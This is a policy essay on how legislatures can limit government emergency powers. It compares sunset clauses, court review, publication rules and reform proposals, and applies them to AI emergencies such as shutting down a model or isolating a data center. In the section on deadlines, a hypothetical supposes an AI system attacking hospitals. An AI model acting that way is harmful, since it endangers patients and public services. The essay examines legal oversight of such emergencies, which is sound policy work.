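Legislators who create powers for a future AI emergency also have to decide how to limit them. Eight common safeguards have an uneven record, and several worked in one country but failed in another.

| Safeguard | Where it held | Where it failed | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | South Korea | Hungary in 2020, US national emergencies | Whether judges would check the facts |
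| Sunset clause | Hungary in May 2026, after a change of government | Hungary from 2021 to 2025, US export controls | Who held the majority, and whether another law could replace the expired one |
| Prior legislative approval | No clear success | Hungary's Act XII | Parliament approved decrees it had not seen |
| Termination by simple majority | South Korea | US border wall, Hungary | The president's veto in one case, a loyal majority in the other |
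| Court review | Steel mills, TikTok and WeChat, eventually tariffs | Hungary until 2026, Kashmir, the June 2026 order | Independent judges and quick temporary orders |
| Fixed exemptions | TikTok in 2020 | The June 2026 order | The exemption covered only one statute |
| Publication of orders | US tariffs and app bans | Indian shutdowns, the letter to Anthropic | Whether officials lost anything by keeping an order secret |
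| Germaneness rule | Partly, in the US trade court in 2025 | Hungary | Whether anyone outside the government enforced it |

### Limits on declaring an emergency

A precise definition of "emergency" does little to restrain a government unless someone outside the government applies it. Hungary's constitution had a short, closed list of triggers, and Orbán's government declared a state of danger over a pandemic even though pandemics weren't on the list. South Korea's constitution uses the looser phrase "similar national emergency", but the country's Constitutional Court examined the facts and removed Yoon.

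The Heritage Foundation doubts that American judges would do the same, and advises Congress against defining "emergency" because any definition would have to be vague enough to cover unforeseen events. Judges also know that a ruling against a fake emergency could limit a president's ability to respond to a real one. Their behavior so far mostly supports this doubt. The Dispatch reports that when Trump used the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century law for wars and invasions, several courts, including some that ruled against him, held that he deserved great deference on the facts.

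Heritage also describes an older American safeguard that seems to have worked. Under the Militia Acts of the 1790s, the president could call out the militia against an insurrection only after a Supreme Court justice or district judge had certified that local law enforcement could not handle it. George Washington obtained this certification before acting against the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794. Congress could require a similar certificate before officials shut down an AI model, since judges already approve urgent search warrants within hours. A judge who hears only the government's side will probably approve most requests, but officials would at least have to put their evidence in writing.

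None of the cases properly tests prior approval, because none of these governments had to win a vote before its emergency took effect. Serbia's government did need parliament to confirm its pandemic emergency. *This time is different?* reports that the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before declaring the emergency, then argued that parliament could not meet. The emergency therefore took effect without confirmation. A rule that requires approval also has to specify what happens without it, most obviously that the emergency ends.

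### Limits on how long it lasts

A majority vote in the legislature was enough to end the emergency in South Korea but not in the United States, where Trump could veto the resolution. Hungary's parliament also needed only a majority to revoke Orbán's authority, but his own party held the majority.

A sunset clause is useful because the power ends unless someone renews it. It did little in Hungary while Orbán's majority kept voting for extensions, but after he lost the election, the state of danger expired on May 13, 2026 without anyone having to repeal it. Governments have also worked around expiry. The Hungarian government declared a new state of danger when the old authorization expired in February 2021, and American presidents used IEEPA to continue export controls after the export law lapsed. A time limit therefore needs a ban on declaring the same emergency again.

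### Limits on what the government does

Courts have the best record of the eight safeguards, but they can be slow. They blocked the app bans before the bans took effect and returned the steel mills after 55 days, but the tariffs lasted more than a year. The difference depended mainly on whether judges were willing to block a measure while the case continued. State courts have also acted against governors. *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin struck down pandemic orders, in part because legislatures had handed over too much power. Courts can do much less about an order that lasts 18 days, like the one against Anthropic, unless someone sues at once and the judge responds within days.

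A fixed exemption lets a judge rule without deciding how dangerous the situation is. The judge in the TikTok case saw some merit in the government's security argument but still blocked the ban, because Congress had exempted informational materials. But that exemption is part of IEEPA, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different law.

People can't challenge an order they haven't seen, though publishing an order doesn't stop it by itself. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic disclosed it. Many Indian states ignored the country's Supreme Court when it told them to publish shutdown orders, apparently without consequence. Congress could deny legal force to unpublished orders, while allowing a short delay in publishing details that would help an attacker. The Brennan Center also wants Congress to see how the executive interprets its emergency powers, since the president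 may be relying on secret claims that no other branch has checked.

A germaneness rule, which requires emergency measures to address the emergency, is easier for judges to apply than a definition of emergency, because they can accept that the crisis is real and still reject the measure. The US trade court did this when it held that the drug-trafficking tariffs did not "deal with" trafficking. Hungary's rule was just as clear, but its Constitutional Court almost never ruled on the substance of a case, so the government could cite the war in Ukraine to justify cutting the tax on sightseeing buses.

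### Do emergencies make democracies decline?

These cases are few, and most are well known because something went wrong. Studies of many countries give a broader picture.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase at 59 percent for the same period and number of countries. Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

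If emergencies are mostly a symptom, the 75 percent figure overstates their harm. An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies are already in trouble and have a 20 percent chance of declining, while the other 80 are healthy and have a 2 percent chance. Declaring an emergency doesn't change either chance, but half of the troubled governments declare one, compared with a tenth of the healthy ones.

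Decline among those that declared: (10 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.02) ÷ 18 = 12 percent

Decline among the rest: (10 × 0.20 + 72 × 0.02) ÷ 82 = 4.2 percent

The countries with emergencies decline almost three times as often, even though the emergencies do no harm. Researchers can adjust for measurable signs of trouble, such as pressure on the courts, but not for a leader's private plans.

During the pandemic, governments in countries with a strong rule of law and a free press were less likely to declare an emergency, according to *This time is different?*. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* likewise describes the abuse of emergency powers as continuing an earlier democratic decline. Hungary is consistent with both accounts. Orbán's government was already prolonging a migration emergency even though the legal conditions for it were not met, but the state of danger then let it take steps by decree,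 such as ending lawsuits, that would otherwise have required an act of parliament.

### What emergency constitutions change

*This time is different?*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, uses daily data on 158 countries from January 1 to May 10, 2020 to study why governments declare emergencies. Constitutional barriers to declaring an emergency had no measurable effect on whether governments declared one, although they did in an earlier study.

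Their estimates support their conclusion that the prospect of extra power mattered, but not that the severity of the epidemic didn't, since declarations also became more likely as recorded infections rose. Leaving emergency powers out of the constitution is not a solution, because their earlier work found that countries without such provisions declare emergencies more often, usually under ordinary statutes.

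The evidence on censorship is also weaker than the study's summary suggests. Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded 132 incidents such as arrests of journalists, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to do these things than governments that hadn't. The constitution did seem to matter in autocracies, where 52 percent of governments with generous constitutional emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of those with few such powers. There was no clear difference among democracies.

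V-Dem, a Sweden-based project that measures democracy, estimated in its brief *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. Researchers found no relationship between actual violations of democratic standards and reported Covid-19 deaths, so there is little sign that the violations saved lives. Reported deaths are an imperfect measure, though, because a government that silences journalists may also hide deaths.

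### The case that governments were restrained

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *The Bound Executive*, after surveying the legal basis for pandemic responses in more than 100 countries and who had checked them. Courts often insisted on proper procedure and weighed restrictions on rights against public health, and some ordered governments to do more against the virus. Many legislatures supervised the response and wrote new laws for it, and local governments pushed back against national governments.

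Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits against a government may show how often it tried to exceed its powers. That is fair, but it doesn't contradict the survey, since a government that often overreaches can also often lose in court. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* makes a different criticism, that local governments are executives too. A mayor who ignores the national government may be protecting residents' rights or imposing a harsher lockdown.

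Ginsburg and Versteeg's explanation for the restraint makes their finding hard to apply to AI. They think an executive is more constrained when a crisis moves slowly, information is spread among many people, and local governments have to carry out the response. A pandemic meets all three conditions, but the theft of a frontier model's weights would meet almost none. It could be over in hours, one company and a few agencies would hold most of the evidence, and local governments would not have to help. Such a theft is closer to a national security crisis, in which they expect executives to be freer. One difference is that the company may know enough to contest the official account, as Anthropic did in June.

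### What American reformers want

A US emergency now continues unless Congress can end it over a veto. Most reform proposals would reverse this, so an emergency would end unless Congress approved it. The president would normally sign the approval, so a majority in each chamber could end an emergency by not voting for it. Since the *Chadha* ruling prevents a binding vote like South Korea's, this is probably the closest substitute available without amending the Constitution.

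*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that Congress should use its present opportunity to begin constraining those powers. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin and Joshua Braver would let a declaration under the National Emergencies Act last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. After that, only new legislation could continue it. The Cato Institute's handbook suggests 20 days and yearly votes after that, and the Brennan Center suggests 30 days. The Heritage Foundation would add a two-year limit that Congress could not extend, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress fund even an army for longer than that at a time.

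The proposals differ most on IEEPA. Braver and Somin would limit actions under it to 30 or 60 days without Congress's approval, and would let courts examine whether an "unusual and extraordinary threat" exists. They would also prohibit sanctions against democratic allies. The Cato handbook would allow 90 days. It points out that more than 90 percent of modern emergencies rely on IEEPA, so a reform that excludes the law would change little.

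The usual reason for leaving IEEPA out is that Congress would have to vote on dozens of uncontroversial sanctions. The Brennan Center counted 51 active emergencies on November 5. Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center, whose plan Cato adopts, proposes putting all continuing sanctions into one yearly vote and allowing only amendments that remove a program. A package vote could easily become a formality, as the renewals of the Defense Production Act did. But a majority could remove a single program, and a president who vetoed the package in protest would end all the sanctions in it.

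Similar bills have advanced in Congress before without becoming law. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, which sets a 30-day limit but exempts IEEPA, passed a Senate committee in 2019. The House passed a 20-day limit in December 2021 as part of the Protecting Our Democracy Act. Lee, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced another bill in June 2023, which died when that Congress ended.

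Of the bills now before Congress, the House rewrite of the Defense Production Act bears most directly on AI, since it would allow most priority orders only in an emergency. Like every pending bill, it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and have a reason to limit a Republican president, but Trump can veto the reform. Heritage warns that legislators tend to worry about emergency power when the other party holds the presidency. Congress could avoid this problem by having the new rules take effect in 2029, since neither party knows who will be president then.

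### Would the proposals have changed the outcome?

Time limits that require congressional approval would very probably have stopped the border wall emergency. Trump declared it in February 2019. Even a 30-day limit would have ended it in March unless both chambers approved it, and both voted against it.

The outcome for the tariffs is less certain. Under Braver and Somin's limits, the measures of February 1, 2025 would have expired in March or early April, and under Cato's in early May. Republicans controlled Congress and might have extended some of them. The Canadian tariffs would have been harder to extend, because the Senate voted in April to end the emergency behind them. House leaders avoided a vote that year, but under the proposed limits the tariffs would have ended without one. Lee's bill would have worked better in this case, because it expressly forbids tariffs under IEEPA and so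 would not have depended on a deadline.

The TikTok and WeChat orders show why the wording of a time limit matters. Trump issued them in August 2020 under an emergency he had declared in May 2019. A 30-day limit on each action would have ended the orders before the bans were due to begin. A limit on the emergency alone might not have affected them, because Congress could already have approved the emergency in a yearly package.

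The proposals would have forced Congress to vote every year on the long-running export control emergency, which most members supported. Exporters would probably have noticed no difference, but legislators would have had a regular occasion to fix the expired law, which they left alone for most of 24 years.

None of these limits would have applied to the June order against Anthropic, which needed no declared emergency, or to the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act. They also would not have restrained Truman, who claimed a power that no statute gave him. Hungary had a version of the main reform for years, requiring parliament to approve each extension. Parliament approved every one, so approval rules give little protection when a single party loyal to the executive controls the legislature.

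### Could a deadline end a needed measure too early?

Suppose officials isolate a data center because an AI system there has been attacking hospitals, and on the fourteenth day engineers still can't say whether it is safe to reconnect. Under a 14-day limit, the order lapses if Congress fails to vote. The June order lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have expired before the government was ready to bring back Fable 5. That would have done no harm if Anthropic was right about the risk, but if the government was right, attackers might have gained several days with a dangerous model.

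An emergency measure could also lapse by accident, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. In the Senate, a minority can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, so 41 senators might be able to end an emergency measure that most of Congress supported. Approval therefore needs a guaranteed vote. Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform* explains that the law already provides expedited procedures for resolutions to end an emergency. A reform could use similar procedures for approval.

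All fifty American governors used sweeping powers during the pandemic. Schwab (2026) thinks many state legislatures then made a mistake by taking away powers that governors had held for generations. Schwab distinguishes limits that paralyze the response from limits that make the governor answer for it. A 14-day deadline on an emergency measure could be either. If it comes with a guaranteed vote and access to the evidence, the president has to explain the measure, but otherwise the deadline may just end it.

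Governments can also do too little. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* points out that some leaders did almost nothing against Covid-19. Leaders who ignore a danger rarely lack the legal power to act, so strict limits aren't an obvious cause of such inaction. But a cautious official might hesitate to start something that Congress could cancel within two weeks.

Goitein sensibly proposes that emergency powers last only until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to respond. The limit then depends on how long legislators need, and Congress can pass a separate law for a danger that lasts for years. Legislators can act quickly when the question is simple, and Heritage notes that Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. An AI emergency would be harder to understand, so two weeks may be too short for a broad order, but a law could give officials longer for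 a narrow one, such as isolating a single site.

A deadline also can't undo what officials do before it. If they copy a company's model weights on the first day, the government still has them after the deadline. For measures like this, limits on what officials may take are more useful than a deadline.

### When the executive uses a different law

Stricter emergency law may lead governments to use other powers instead. *This time is different?* compared democracies by how much power their executives already had to issue decrees in normal times. Where that power was low, 79 percent declared a pandemic emergency, compared with 41 or 60 percent where it was high, depending on how much more power an emergency would have given the executive. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government locked down the whole country without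 involving parliament. These are simple comparisons, and the pattern was less consistent in autocracies, but they suggest that many governments treat normal decree powers and emergency powers as substitutes.

The Israel Democracy Institute studied five countries that had been stable democracies before they declined. It found that their governments used formal emergency powers, other laws that gave them much the same powers, and talk of emergencies to make measures seem urgent. Because all five declined, the comparison can't show how often governments use such methods without harming democracy. It does show that reforming formal emergency powers would address only part of the problem.

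Trump similarly switched laws when he replaced the emergency tariffs with new ones under trade statutes. He has also claimed broad power to ban imports, but Somin (2026) argues in *The President Doesn’t Have Unlimited Power to Impose Import Bans* that most legal limits on tariffs also apply to bans.

Using ordinary law instead of emergency powers doesn't always weaken the checks on a president, since Section 301 has more of them than IEEPA, though export law has fewer. If Congress tightened only the NEA and IEEPA, a president who wanted to shut down an AI model would have even more reason to do it through a Commerce Department letter.

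Congress could apply the safeguards to specific actions, whichever law officials cited. Any order that took a model offline or closed a data center would then need published reasons and would lapse after a fixed time unless approved. That rule would have covered Lutnick's letter, but not the government's request two weeks later that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request was not an order, although OpenAI had reason to feel pressure after seeing what happened to a competitor.
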